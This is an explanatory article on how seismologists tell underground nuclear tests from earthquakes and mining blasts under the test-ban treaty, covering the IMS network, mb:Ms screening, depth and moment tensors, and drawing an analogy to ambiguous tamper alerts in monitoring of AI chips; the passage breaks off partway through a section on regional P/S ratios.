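# Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes and mining blasts, as a model for ambiguous alarms in AI chip monitoring

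## What does a test-ban monitor record, and why are some events hard to label?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1996, forbids nuclear explosions for any purpose and in any environment. It aims to keep states from using tests to improve their nuclear weapons or develop new types. To support the ban, a worldwide network of sensors records signals that could come from a nuclear explosion. Nearly all of these signals have some other cause, usually an earthquake. Forensic seismologists work out the cause from the recordings.

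The ban has no lower limit. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the treaty sets no threshold from which the prohibition begins, so a test equal to a few tonnes of conventional explosive is as much a breach as a large one. (CTBTO is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. It will formally exist only once the treaty takes effect, and until then a Preparatory Commission in Vienna does its work under the same abbreviation.)

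The treaty has not taken effect, although it had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications after Tonga ratified it in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). It must first be ratified by all 44 states listed in an annex, the states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Nine of these ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

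The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which a team goes to the suspected place and looks for evidence of a test, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force. For now, a government trying to identify a seismic event in another country has to rely on recordings made outside the site and whatever its own intelligence services collect.

### The network and its output

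The International Monitoring System (IMS) will consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its state at the end of 2025:

| Station type | What it records | Certified | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 110 | 120 |
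| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified, bringing the total to 307 of 337 facilities. Certified stations do not always deliver data. In 2024, average availability was about 88 percent for the primary seismic stations and 84 percent for the auxiliary ones, below the specified minimum of more than 98 percent. These gaps hardly matter for a large event, which dozens of other stations record, but one missing station may be a serious loss for a small event that only a handful could have recorded.

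Radionuclide stations can supply the most direct proof of a nuclear test. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a manual chapter by the organisation's staff, explain that many of the detectable substances arise only from nuclear fission, so finding them can be unequivocal evidence of a nuclear explosion. But if the explosion is underground, the rock may trap its radioactive products. Coyne and colleagues consider underground the most likely place for a secret test, because sound and radioactivity would reveal one in the air or the sea, and they note that every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground. Identification therefore depends mostly on seismic data.

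Those data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software there produces a first list of events about one hour after real time and improved lists after four and six hours, and analysts then correct the result by hand. An event can appear in the final product, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, only if at least three primary stations recorded it (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*). Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, estimate that about 17 percent of the events in the final bulletin were missed by the software and found by analysts, most of them below magnitude 4.

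*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, counts 34,849 events in the bulletin for 2024. In most years since 2009 the total has been between 34,000 and 39,000. The IDC distributes the data and its own analysis, and leaves the states to decide whether any event was a violation.

### Waves, magnitude and yield

A sudden disturbance underground sends out several kinds of seismic wave. P waves are compressional waves, which move the rock back and forth along their direction of travel, as sound waves move air. S waves are slower shear waves, which move the rock from side to side across their direction of travel. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, are slower still. At a station 3,000 km from the source, the P wave arrives after about six minutes, the S wave after about ten, and the surface waves after roughly a quarter of an hour.

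Distance also affects how clean the record is. Teleseismic waves, recorded more than about 2,000 km from the source, travel mostly through the deep mantle, where the rock is fairly uniform, and arrive as comparatively simple pulses. Regional waves, recorded at nearer stations, travel through the crust and upper mantle. They are stronger, but the varied rock along their path distorts them, and the distortion differs by region.

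Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude, an idea that goes back to Charles Richter's work on Californian earthquakes in the 1930s. The body-wave magnitude, written mb, comes from the P wave:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

Here A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave (usually about one second), and Q corrects for the distance and depth of the source, since waves weaken as they travel. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, is calculated in a similar way from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit of magnitude corresponds to a tenfold difference in amplitude.

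Each station gives its own estimate of an event's magnitude, and the published figure is an average. Even after corrections, the station estimates scatter by 0.20 to 0.25 magnitude units. If the errors at different stations are independent, averaging over 25 stations reduces an uncertainty of 0.25 to 0.05, while averaging over three reduces it only to 0.14.

For an explosion, magnitude also indicates yield, the energy released, measured in kilotons (kt) of TNT. One kiloton is 1,000 tonnes. The relation between magnitude and yield varies by place and has to be fitted to past explosions of known yield. For explosions in hard rock below the water table at the Nevada Test Site, a standard fit is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. For the former Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, it is mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y. An event of magnitude 4.45 would be a 1 kt explosion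 at Semipalatinsk but one of about 4.5 kt in Nevada, mainly because the mantle below Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the P wave. Where nobody has ever tested, the constants have to be estimated from places with similar geology. A tester can also deliberately make the relation fail by firing the device in a large cavity, which weakens the waves it sends out. This is called decoupling.

These figures show how much harder the present treaty is to monitor than its predecessor. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kt. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Research Council, 1997) puts the largest Soviet explosions under it at a magnitude of about 6.1, which matches the Semipalatinsk formula's result for 150 kt. Such explosions were easy to detect and identify, but their exact yield was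 disputed. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, when Washington and Moscow were renegotiating the matter, calls yield estimation "remarkably contentious" and the other steps easy. Under a total ban, the exact yield has no legal weight, and monitors must instead determine whether a small event was an explosion at all. The negotiators of the 1990s compared network designs against a notional test of 1 kt, less than a hundredth of the old limit.

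### What the sources do to the rock

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions. In the ideal case, every station records a first movement away from the source, and there are no S waves because the rock does not shear. Real explosions produce some S waves because the rock cracks, layers near the source convert part of the P wave, and the shock may release strain already in the ground.

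An earthquake begins when two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. The slip pushes rock outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. It also shears the rock strongly, so the S waves and surface waves are large relative to the P wave. Most earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can place a bomb.

Quarries and mines usually break rock by setting explosive charges in many drill holes and firing them in sequence, with short delays between them. This breaks the rock better and shakes the neighbourhood less than a single blast would. The seismic record contains overlapping signals from many small explosions spread over a fraction of a second or more. A mine collapse is roughly the reverse of an explosion. The roof falls and the surrounding rock moves inward, so the first movement at a distant station is towards the source.

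A chemical charge fired all at once produces nearly the same seismic waves as a nuclear explosion of equal energy. Seismic data can support a finding that an event was an explosion, but showing that it was nuclear takes radioactive evidence, an inspection, or other non-seismic information.

### Detecting, locating and identifying

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) divides monitoring into detection, location and identification, followed by characterisation and attribution. Detecting an event means establishing that a signal stands out from the background noise and that signals at several stations belong together. Locating it means using the arrival times to work out its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. Stations built as arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres, help by showing the direction a wave came from. The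 location needs to be precise because the treaty limits the area of an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. Identification means finding the cause of the event, and it needs more from the data than detection or location does.

As events get smaller, identification usually fails before detection does. A monitor can detect an event from the P wave alone, which arrives first, while the record is still quiet. Identifying the event requires comparing the P wave with another measurement, such as the S wave, the surface waves or a reliable depth, and that measurement is often lost in the noise while the P wave is still visible. Explosions add to the difficulty because they generate weak surface waves to begin with. If a small event shows a P wave and no surface waves, it may have been an explosion, or it may have been an earthquake too small for its surface waves to register at the available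 stations.

There are also more candidate events at lower magnitudes. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and there are many small mining blasts and rockbursts (sudden failures of stressed rock in mines). Few stations record each small event, so averages rest on little data. Attempts at concealment become plausible at low magnitudes, because a test has to be small to be muffled.

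After the IDC publishes its bulletin, an automatic procedure removes events that are confidently not explosions. Villagrán and colleagues found that, from 2012 to 2024, the procedure could remove 45 percent of events just above magnitude 3.5 and lacked the data to judge another 38 percent. Among the largest events, it removed 95 percent and lacked data for about 2 percent. It does not consider events below 3.5, which are more than a third of the total. Seismologists can do better than these numbers suggest, since the procedure uses a few cautious rules and a national laboratory can examine a single event in much greater detail with extra stations. Where nearby stations have recorded many earlier events of known cause, seismologists can identify events as small as the smallest they can detect. The network as a whole has no such coverage, and CTBTO (2026) puts its present limit for identification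 at about 500 tonnes of TNT, a figure that became important in the dispute over a small event near China's Lop Nor test site.

### False alarms and missed violations

A wrong label is either a false alarm, where a benign event such as an earthquake is labeled a breach, or a missed violation, where a breach is labeled benign. Requiring stronger proof of a breach reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, so reducing both requires better measurements.

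This choice depends heavily on how rare real tests are. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. A rule that mislabelled only one benign event in a thousand would have raised about 35 false alarms from the 2024 bulletin, several times the number of tests in thirty years. Almost any alarm from such a rule would be false, however accurate the rule looked in a trial with equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions. The harms from the two kinds of error are also unequal and hard to compare. A false alarm may lead one government to accuse another of breaking its word, or to resume testing in reply, while a missed violation lets a state gain from a secret test and perhaps repeat it.

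Anyone who monitored AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, would face a similar problem. Suppose that states have agreed to limit how these chips may be used, and that sensors in each chip or its enclosure guard against interference. An inspector would sometimes receive a tamper alert, meaning any signal from the chip or enclosure that could indicate interference, such as a seal registering as broken, a jump in temperature or a device that stops transmitting. The cause may be a benign fault, meaning a failure or sensor trigger that nobody intended, or somebody may have opened the case to get round the limits. The parallel is an inference from similarities between the two tasks, but the IMS does have a small example of the same problem. Along with ground motion, its seismic stations transmit a signal that shows whether the door or lid of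 the instrument vault is open, which Coyne and colleagues describe as a measure to protect the data. The signal is the same whether a technician or an intruder opened the vault. An inspector who misjudged a chip alert would either accuse an operator whose cooling had failed or leave an altered chip in use and recorded as sound.

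## Which measurements identify events recorded around the world?

In 1958, experts meeting in Geneva recognised that seismology might be the only way to detect and identify an underground explosion. Richards and Zavales note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring a test ban were all apparent by 1963. The earliest work on identification used stations in the western United States, less than 1,700 km from the source, with discouraging results. Then an experimental array in Wyoming recorded clear P waves from presumed explosions in Kazakhstan and Algeria, and seismologists realised that signals from 3,000 to 10,000 km away might be more useful. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) reviews the methods that followed.

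Two of these methods, location and depth, can clear an event of suspicion but cannot show that it was an explosion. The other two compare mb with Ms and estimate the moment tensor, a description of the forces at the source. Both depend on what happened at the source, so they can also add to suspicion. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes an early trial of automatic screening. The prototype IDC applied rules on depth, offshore location and Ms against mb, along with comparisons of regional waves, to more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, two of which were nuclear tests at Lop Nor.

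### Location

A secret test beneath the open ocean would need a drilling ship and a hole in the seabed, and an explosion in the water itself would be easy for hydrophones to detect. The IDC's rule therefore screens out an offshore event where the water has at least a set depth, if hydrophones with a clear path to it recorded nothing resembling an underwater blast.

Water transmits the energy of an explosion efficiently. A 10-ton chemical explosion in the North Sea in 1971 produced P waves that stations in Brazil and Australia detected. The gas bubble from an underwater blast also swells and collapses several times, sending out pulses at regular intervals. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in 2000, the second and larger of the two explosions on board produced pulses about 0.7 seconds apart. That interval, combined with the depth and magnitude, gave a yield of about five tons of TNT.

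The rule is weaker near a coast, where the margin of error around the location may include land, and where islands or shallow water can block the path to the hydrophones. On land, location helps much less. A test is implausible if there is no shaft or tunnel near the event, but confirming that there is none takes satellite images or other intelligence. An event on a test site is not necessarily a test, either. *Isotropic and Nonisotropic Components of Earthquakes and Nuclear Explosions* (Levshin, Ritzwoller and colleagues, 2000) started from 14 events on the Lop Nor site between 1990 and 1996, of which eight were nuclear explosions and six were earthquakes.

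### Depth

Nobody can place a nuclear device 10 km underground, so a source that is certainly deeper than that is natural. The IDC's rule requires 97.5 percent confidence that the depth exceeds 10 km, and adds a constant allowance (20 km, for example) for errors in the Earth model used in the calculation. According to Bowers and Selby, the rule removes about 15 percent of the events in the bulletin.

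Arrival times alone are a poor guide to depth. P waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downwards, so a deeper source shortens their travel times by nearly the same amount at every distant station. In rock where P waves travel at 6 km per second, an extra 10 km of depth shortens the journey to a station 3,300 km away by about 1.5 seconds and to one 10,000 km away by about 1.6 seconds. A source 10 km deeper that went off 1.5 seconds later would therefore produce almost the same arrival times. Times from regional stations do not solve the problem, and depth estimates from arrival times are usually unreliable for anything shallower than 50 km.

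Echoes from the surface give a better estimate of depth. Some of the energy travels up from the source, reflects off the ground above it and follows the direct P wave to the station. Seismologists call this echo pP if the upward leg was a P wave and sP if it was an S wave. The delay between P and pP grows with depth and hardly depends on when the event occurred. It is about three seconds for a source at 10 km and about 0.3 seconds for a source at 1 km. The shorter delay is less than one cycle of the P wave, so the two waves overlap and an analyst cannot separate them by eye.

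Even for deeper events, analysts have found the echoes harder to pick out routinely than they expected, because other reflections and scattered waves arrive at the same time. If they find possible echoes at three or more distant stations, they can check them by comparing amplitudes. An earthquake radiates more strongly in some directions than in others, so the strengths of the echoes pP and sP relative to the direct P wave must fit a pattern that can be predicted for an earthquake of a given type and depth.

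A well-measured depth of 40 km rules out an explosion, but a depth of 5 km does not settle the question, since many earthquakes are that shallow. Showing that a suspicious event was shallow is still useful, because deep earthquakes can resemble explosions in other ways. A short-period surface wave known as Rg indicates a source less than about 3 km down, though it rarely travels farther than 150 km. Another sign is the absence of the echo expected from a deeper source. Most distant stations recorded unusually complicated P waves from Pakistan's nuclear test of 28 May 1998, but at least three, in Australia, Antarctica and the United States, recorded simple ones. Bowers and colleagues showed in 2002 that no earthquake at a depth of 5 km or more could have produced those three records.

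### Body waves against surface waves

The most important long-range discriminant, written mb:Ms, compares the strength of seismic waves at a period of about one second (mb) with their strength at about 20 seconds (Ms). It came from observations in the 1960s that presumed underground explosions usually had a smaller Ms than earthquakes with the same mb.

The surface waves in question are mainly Rayleigh waves, which roll the ground up and down. (Love waves, the other kind, shake it from side to side.) In Bormann and Dewey (2012), in *The new IASPEI standards for determining magnitudes from digital data*, the standard formula for the 20-second magnitude is

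Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀ Δ + 0.3

where A is the vertical ground movement in nanometres, T is the period, which must lie between 18 and 22 seconds, and Δ is the distance in degrees around the globe, each about 111 km.

A station in Pasadena, California, recorded both Kearsarge, an American nuclear test in Nevada that was part of a joint verification experiment with the Soviet Union, and an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain. The explosion measured 5.6 and the earthquake 5.7 on the local magnitude scale, which uses short-period waves, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger.

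Stevens and Day (1985), in *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, combined six computer simulations of earthquakes with eight models of explosions in different materials to try to explain the difference, and identified four causes.

The largest effect comes from the duration of the source. An explosion pushes outward almost instantly from a small volume of rock, while an earthquake rupture spreads across a fault plane that may be kilometres long. If the rupture takes several seconds, it still produces 20-second waves at nearly full strength, but the one-second waves from different parts of the fault partly cancel. The earthquake's mb is therefore low for its Ms. Stevens and Day put this effect at about 0.5 magnitude units for large events. It disappears below about mb 4.5, because a small fault breaks too quickly for the one-second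 waves to cancel.

The second difference is the pattern of the forces. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which generates Rayleigh waves less efficiently than the slip of an earthquake does. This adds about 0.35 units, on average, to the separation between explosions and earthquakes. Earthquakes also scatter by about half a unit either way, because the strength of the P wave depends on how the fault is oriented towards the stations.

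The third is the rock around the source. Stiff, dense rock raises the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave amplitude, which is roughly proportional to the square root of ρα³, where ρ is the rock's density and α is its P-wave speed. For example, increasing the density from 2.3 to 2.7 g/cm³ and the P-wave speed from 4 to 6 km per second doubles the ratio, a difference of 0.3 magnitude units. Earthquakes usually start in deeper, stiffer rock than explosions do.

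The last cause is the pP echo. For large, deeply buried explosions, it adds to the P wave and improves the separation, but for small, shallow ones it can cancel part of the P wave and lower mb. Stevens and Day concluded that the method would identify most events correctly, with some overlap at small magnitudes.

The method also fails for certain earthquakes at larger magnitudes. On 13 March 2003, an event of mb 4.3 near the Lop Nor test site produced simple P waves with an upward first movement at every distant station, as an explosion would. In 2005, Selby and colleagues found that one block of rock had been pushed up over another, about 6 km down, along a fault sloping at about 40 degrees. Theory had predicted trouble with such earthquakes since 1972. The steep downward rays all leave from the part of the pattern that pushes outward. The echo from the surface arrives too soon to be told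 apart from the P wave and may strengthen it. The Rayleigh waves have a gap at a period that depends on the depth, which can reduce Ms. The gap's position in the spectrum also constrains the depth, which helped to resolve the 2003 case. The 2005 study used surface waves from 16 stations, most of them outside the IMS.

### The screening line and the North Korean tests

To use mb:Ms automatically, the IDC needs a line on a plot of Ms against mb, with events above it counted as earthquakes. Its first experimental line was

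Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

The table below compares six events with this line. The magnitudes for 2009 come from *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012), those for the 1995 test from Levshin and colleagues, and the rest from Bowers and Selby. The last two columns are calculated from these magnitudes.

| Event | Cause | mb | Ms | mb − Ms | Old line at this mb |
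| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lop Nor, 15 May 1995 | Nuclear test | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.43 |
| India, 11 May 1998 | Nuclear test | 5.0 | 3.32 | 1.68 | 4.05 |
| Pakistan, 28 May 1998 | Nuclear test | 4.9 | 3.44 | 1.46 | 3.93 |
| North Korea, 9 October 2006 | Nuclear test | 3.94 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| North Korea, 25 May 2009 | Nuclear test | 4.62 | 3.69 | 0.93 | 3.58 |
| Near Lop Nor, 13 March 2003 | Earthquake | 4.3 | 3.63 | 0.67 | 3.18 |

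Both North Korean tests had an Ms about 0.1 above the old line, on the earthquake side. The IDC's procedure narrowly kept the 2009 test on the list of possible explosions, and only because it allowed for measurement uncertainty. Anderson and Selby take 1.4 as the typical mb − Ms for an explosion, so the 2009 test's surface waves were about three times as large as expected for an explosion with its mb.

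Part of the problem was the line's slope of 1.25, which let smaller events have a larger difference between mb and Ms and still pass as earthquakes: about 0.7 at mb 6.1, 1.05 at mb 4.6 and 1.2 at mb 3.9. The 1995 Lop Nor test and the 2006 North Korean test had nearly the same difference, but the larger Lop Nor test fell well below the line and the North Korean test just above it.

Selby, Marshall and Bowers (2012), in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, preferred a slope of 1, so that the same difference applies at every size. The IDC's present rule has this form. As Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote it from the IDC's manual, the procedure removes an event if

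mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

where σ is the uncertainty of the difference. Leaving the uncertainty term aside, the old and new lines cross at about mb 6.2, and below that the new one is stricter about what counts as an earthquake. Both North Korean tests in the table are now on the explosion side of the line, by 0.47 and 0.29 units.

The stricter rule leaves more earthquakes on the list for national laboratories to examine. The 2003 event near Lop Nor, which detailed study showed to be an earthquake, was 0.45 units clear of the old line. Its difference of 0.67 misses the new limit by 0.03, so the revised rule would not remove it. The extra work seems reasonable, given that the old line put two real tests on the wrong side.

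### An empirical rule without a full theory

The revision moved the line without explaining why the North Korean tests had such large surface waves. After the third test, Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, wrote that the physical basis of the method was "still not fully understood", and cited these tests as the evidence. He examined whether yield, depth of burial and the absorption of P waves could contribute. Rock that absorbs P waves beneath a site lowers mb but barely changes Ms, which brings an explosion's measurements closer to those of earthquakes. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions on the mb:Ms Criterion*, studied secondary sources, which are movements that an explosion sets off in the surrounding rock and that produce additional surface waves.

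There is good evidence that slip triggered by an explosion can be large. A simple explosion model predicts which way the ground should first move when the Rayleigh wave arrives. After India's test of 11 May 1998, every station that recorded the Rayleigh waves showed the opposite movement. Seismologists usually attribute this to tectonic release, in which the explosion frees strain already stored in the rock and the resulting slip produces stronger waves than the explosion itself. Ekström and Richards (1994) examined 71 presumed tests at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, and found four with Rayleigh waves reversed in all directions and three more in which reversal dominated.

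If released strain can produce larger surface waves than the explosion does, it is unclear why mb:Ms works. Toksöz and Kehrer argued in 1972 that the strain released in Nevada acts like sideways slip on a vertical fault, which strengthens the Rayleigh waves in some directions and weakens them in others, so an average over stations all round the source is unaffected. Bowers and Selby object that this does not explain Shagan River or the Indian test, where the slip was apparently of another kind. Still, the explosions with abnormal surface waves that seismologists have studied do separate from earthquakes on mb:Ms. The case for the method therefore rests on past explosions, most of them at a handful of sites, and it is weakest for a country testing somewhere new.

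Tectonic release also makes it less reliable to identify events by their Love waves. An ideal explosion produces no Love waves because it does not shear the rock, so strong Love waves should indicate an earthquake. But the 1998 Pakistani nuclear test produced larger Love waves than Rayleigh waves at stations in Saudi Arabia and Thailand. *Determination of Love- and Rayleigh-Wave Magnitudes for Earthquakes and Explosions* (Bonner, 2012) compared magnitudes from the two wave types and correctly identified 246 of 264 earthquakes but only 57 of 82 explosions.

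Seismologists also disagree about whether explosions and earthquakes remain distinguishable when they are small. Besides the simulations by Stevens and Day, Bowers and Selby cite observations in which the two groups converge at about mb 4.5 and below. But Bonner and colleagues reported in 2006 that the groups diverge around the Nevada Test Site. The National Research Council also compared local magnitude with long-period source strength in the southwestern United States and found that the groups stayed apart at all sizes, although several earthquakes fell close to the explosions. The answer may depend on the region. Below mb 4.0 to 4.5, the 20-second waves are often too weak to measure. Methods that allow shorter-period waves can measure somewhat smaller events, and one of them provided the Ms for the 2003 earthquake near Lop Nor.

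### Errors in the magnitudes

The threshold of 0.64 is small compared with some of the errors that can enter mb and Ms, partly because agencies measure them differently. Bormann and Dewey report that for earthquakes, mb from the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC) is on average about 0.4 units higher than mb from the IDC. For the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, the gap was 1.3. The two centres filter the records differently, measure the P wave over time windows of different lengths, and correct differently for distance and depth, yet they publish the results under the same symbol. Values of Ms from different formulas can also differ by up to 0.6 units, especially for smaller earthquakes at stations within 30 degrees. An analyst who took mb from one bulletin and Ms from another could move an event across the line without noticing.

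The gap affected the IDC's first screening line. Its designers had few explosions with IDC magnitudes, so they used the NEIC's explosion magnitudes and subtracted the average gap they had found for earthquakes, 0.4 in mb and 0.1 in Ms. Later studies found practically no difference between the two centres' mb values for explosions. The correction had therefore shifted the reference explosions towards the earthquakes and made the line more cautious than the data required, though still not cautious enough for North Korea's tests.

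Magnitudes also vary from station to station. Selby, Bowers and colleagues (2003), in *Empirical path and station corrections for surface-wave magnitude, Ms*, tried to correct for the waves' route and for conditions at each station, both of which change the Ms of a single event. The average magnitude of a weak event is also biased upward, because a station reports an amplitude only if the wave stands out from the noise, and stations that receive weaker waves report nothing. Statisticians can correct for this by treating each missing report as evidence that the wave at that station was below a certain size. In preliminary simulations, the bias in mb became negligible above about 4.5 for the IMS primary network, which was then incomplete.

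A more serious error is to measure the wrong event's surface waves. A large earthquake's surface waves can last for hours and hide the signal of a smaller event, as happened with Pakistan's second test, on 30 May 1998, about half an hour after an earthquake in Afghanistan. If the software assigns one event's waves to another, the resulting Ms looks valid but is wrong. The NEIC bulletin contained such an error for the Indian test of 1998, and the error misled some researchers before others recalculated Ms as 3.32.

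Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022), in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, traced how this happens at the IDC. The software first forms an event from its P waves and then predicts when the surface waves should reach each station. It checks candidate signals for dispersion, the gradual spreading of a surface wave that occurs because its different frequencies travel at different speeds. The check can fail in three situations:

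- The software does not look for an event's surface waves more than 100 degrees away, so waves that have travelled farther may be credited to a smaller event closer to the station.
- Some earthquakes produce clear surface waves but no detectable P wave. The bulletin has no entry for them, and their surface waves may end up with an unrelated event.
- Close to a source, surface waves have had little time to spread out, so a sharp pulse from a distant earthquake can pass for one.

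An earthquake of Ms 4.6 in Colombia on 23 February 2022 contaminated the magnitudes of two events in the western Pacific that occurred three and five minutes later. Removing the false readings lowered both magnitudes by 0.2 units. The magnitude of a 2019 event in Iran fell from 3.2 to 2.8 once Condon and colleagues removed a reading that belonged to an earthquake in Chile. A small event at Leighton Buzzard, in England, had an Ms of 4.2 based on four stations, but all four had apparently recorded waves from an earthquake near Tonga, so the event had no valid Ms.

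The intruding waves mostly come from a larger event shortly before, so the error tends to raise Ms and make an explosion look more like an earthquake. The 2009 North Korean test is on the explosion side of the present line by 0.29 units. The error in the Iranian case was larger than that, so a similar mistake could have moved the test to the earthquake side, at least before the allowance for uncertainty. Condon and colleagues called for a study of how common such errors are.

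### The moment tensor

A moment tensor describes the source in more detail than two magnitudes can. Its six independent numbers represent the source as pairs of forces, some pushing or pulling along three perpendicular axes and others shearing the rock. The average of the three values along the axes is the isotropic part, which is positive if the rock moves outward in all directions and negative if it moves inward. It is zero for pure slip on a fault, which seismologists call a double couple.

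Seismologists have to infer these numbers from the records. Alvizuri and colleagues describe a search in which a computer proposes a source, calculates the seismograms it would produce, compares them with the real ones, and repeats this 40 million times. They plot the results on a scale from −90 degrees for a pure collapse to +90 for a pure explosion. The best fits for the six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017 ranged from 53 to 66 degrees, and the best fit for a collapse eight minutes after the last test was −76. The best fits for two South Korean earthquakes, in 2016 and 2017, were both −3. The result for the 2017 earthquake, which was only about 3 km deep, is less certain, because a calculation that weighted all the solutions by probability peaked at −45 degrees, halfway to a pure collapse.

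Levshin and colleagues tested whether the isotropic part could separate explosions from shallow earthquakes at Lop Nor. From the 14 events on the site they kept the ten with clear surface waves at several stations, seven explosions and three earthquakes. They modelled each event as an explosion at the surface plus a double couple at some depth below, which for an explosion stands for tectonic release. The search then looked for the combination that best fitted both the direction of the first P movements and the strength of the Love and Rayleigh waves at periods of 20 to 70 seconds. They expressed the balance between the two parts as an angle φ:

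tan φ = (strength of the isotropic part) / (strength of the double couple)

An angle of 0 degrees means a pure earthquake and 90 degrees a pure explosion. The angle for the explosions was generally about 10 to 50 degrees, so the isotropic part was about 20 to 120 percent as strong as the double couple. The test of 5 October 1993 may be an exception, because its range of 0 to 15 degrees does not exclude an earthquake. The angle was indistinguishable from zero for all three earthquakes and for two more in Gansu province that the researchers added for comparison.

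Depth separated the events less clearly. The explosions' double couples lay between 0 and 3 km, and the earthquakes at 3, 17 and 31 km. One earthquake and three of the explosions were all at 3 km, so only the isotropic part distinguished them. The test of 10 June 1994 shows that this information comes from the Rayleigh waves. A pure earthquake model explained the first P movements just as well as a model that included an explosion, but the Rayleigh waves fitted much better with the explosion included.

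This evidence is encouraging but thin. The explosions had mb values of 5.8 to 6.5, far above the size at which identification is hard, and the earthquakes were all smaller, at 4.6 to 5.4. Each event had between 5 and 16 usable surface-wave records. Levshin and colleagues did not know how often an ordinary shallow earthquake would appear to have an isotropic part, and said further work was needed to establish that false-alarm rate.

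Later work has improved the method without removing this difficulty. In *Moment Tensor and Source Characteristics of Nuclear Explosions*, Kintner, Modrak and colleagues (2023) recovered isotropic solutions for historical Lop Nor tests despite sparse and noisy records. Using a model of the Earth specific to western China greatly reduced the uncertainty compared with a global average. They also found that when few stations are available, a change in the source's type, depth or yield can compensate for a change in another of these and fit the records about as well.

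## What can be done with small events that few stations record?

Comparing mb with Ms stops working for small events because their surface waves are lost in the constant background motion of the ground. With the typical difference of 1.4 between the two magnitudes, an explosion of mb 4.0 has an Ms of about 2.6. By the standard formula, its 20-second waves move the ground 3,300 km away by about 14 nanometres, which is close to the background motion even at a quiet site. At mb 3.0 the movement is about 1.4 nanometres, far too small to pick out. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) lists the IDC's magnitudes for North Korea's six nuclear tests, and the smallest test, with an mb of 4.08, has no Ms.

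For such events, monitors use regional stations, where both P and S waves are strong enough to measure. The main discriminant is the P/S ratio, the amplitude of the P waves divided by that of the S waves in the same frequency band. Explosions have a higher ratio than earthquakes because they mostly push rock outward, while earthquakes shear it. Kitov and Rozhkov report that in earlier work, chiefly around test sites, the ratio separated explosions from earthquakes about as well as mb:Ms does, and for much smaller events.

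### Measuring and correcting the ratio

The crust and upper mantle split P and S waves into several arrivals, which seismologists call phases. Pn is a P wave that travels along the top of the mantle, and Pg is a P wave that stays in the crust. Sn is an S wave that travels through the uppermost mantle. Lg consists of S waves that bounce within the crust, and it is often the largest wave on a regional record. Analysts must choose which P phase to divide by which S phase, and the best pair varies from place to place.

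The analyst then finds the chosen phases by their speed. In *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions*, Kim, Fisk and Bottone studied Soviet tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, using records from the Norwegian array NORSAR. They looked for S waves that had travelled at 3.5 to 4.5 km per second. These waves cover the 2,280 km to Norway in roughly 8.4 to 10.9 minutes. Filters split the record into frequency bands, and the analyst calculates a separate ratio for each band.

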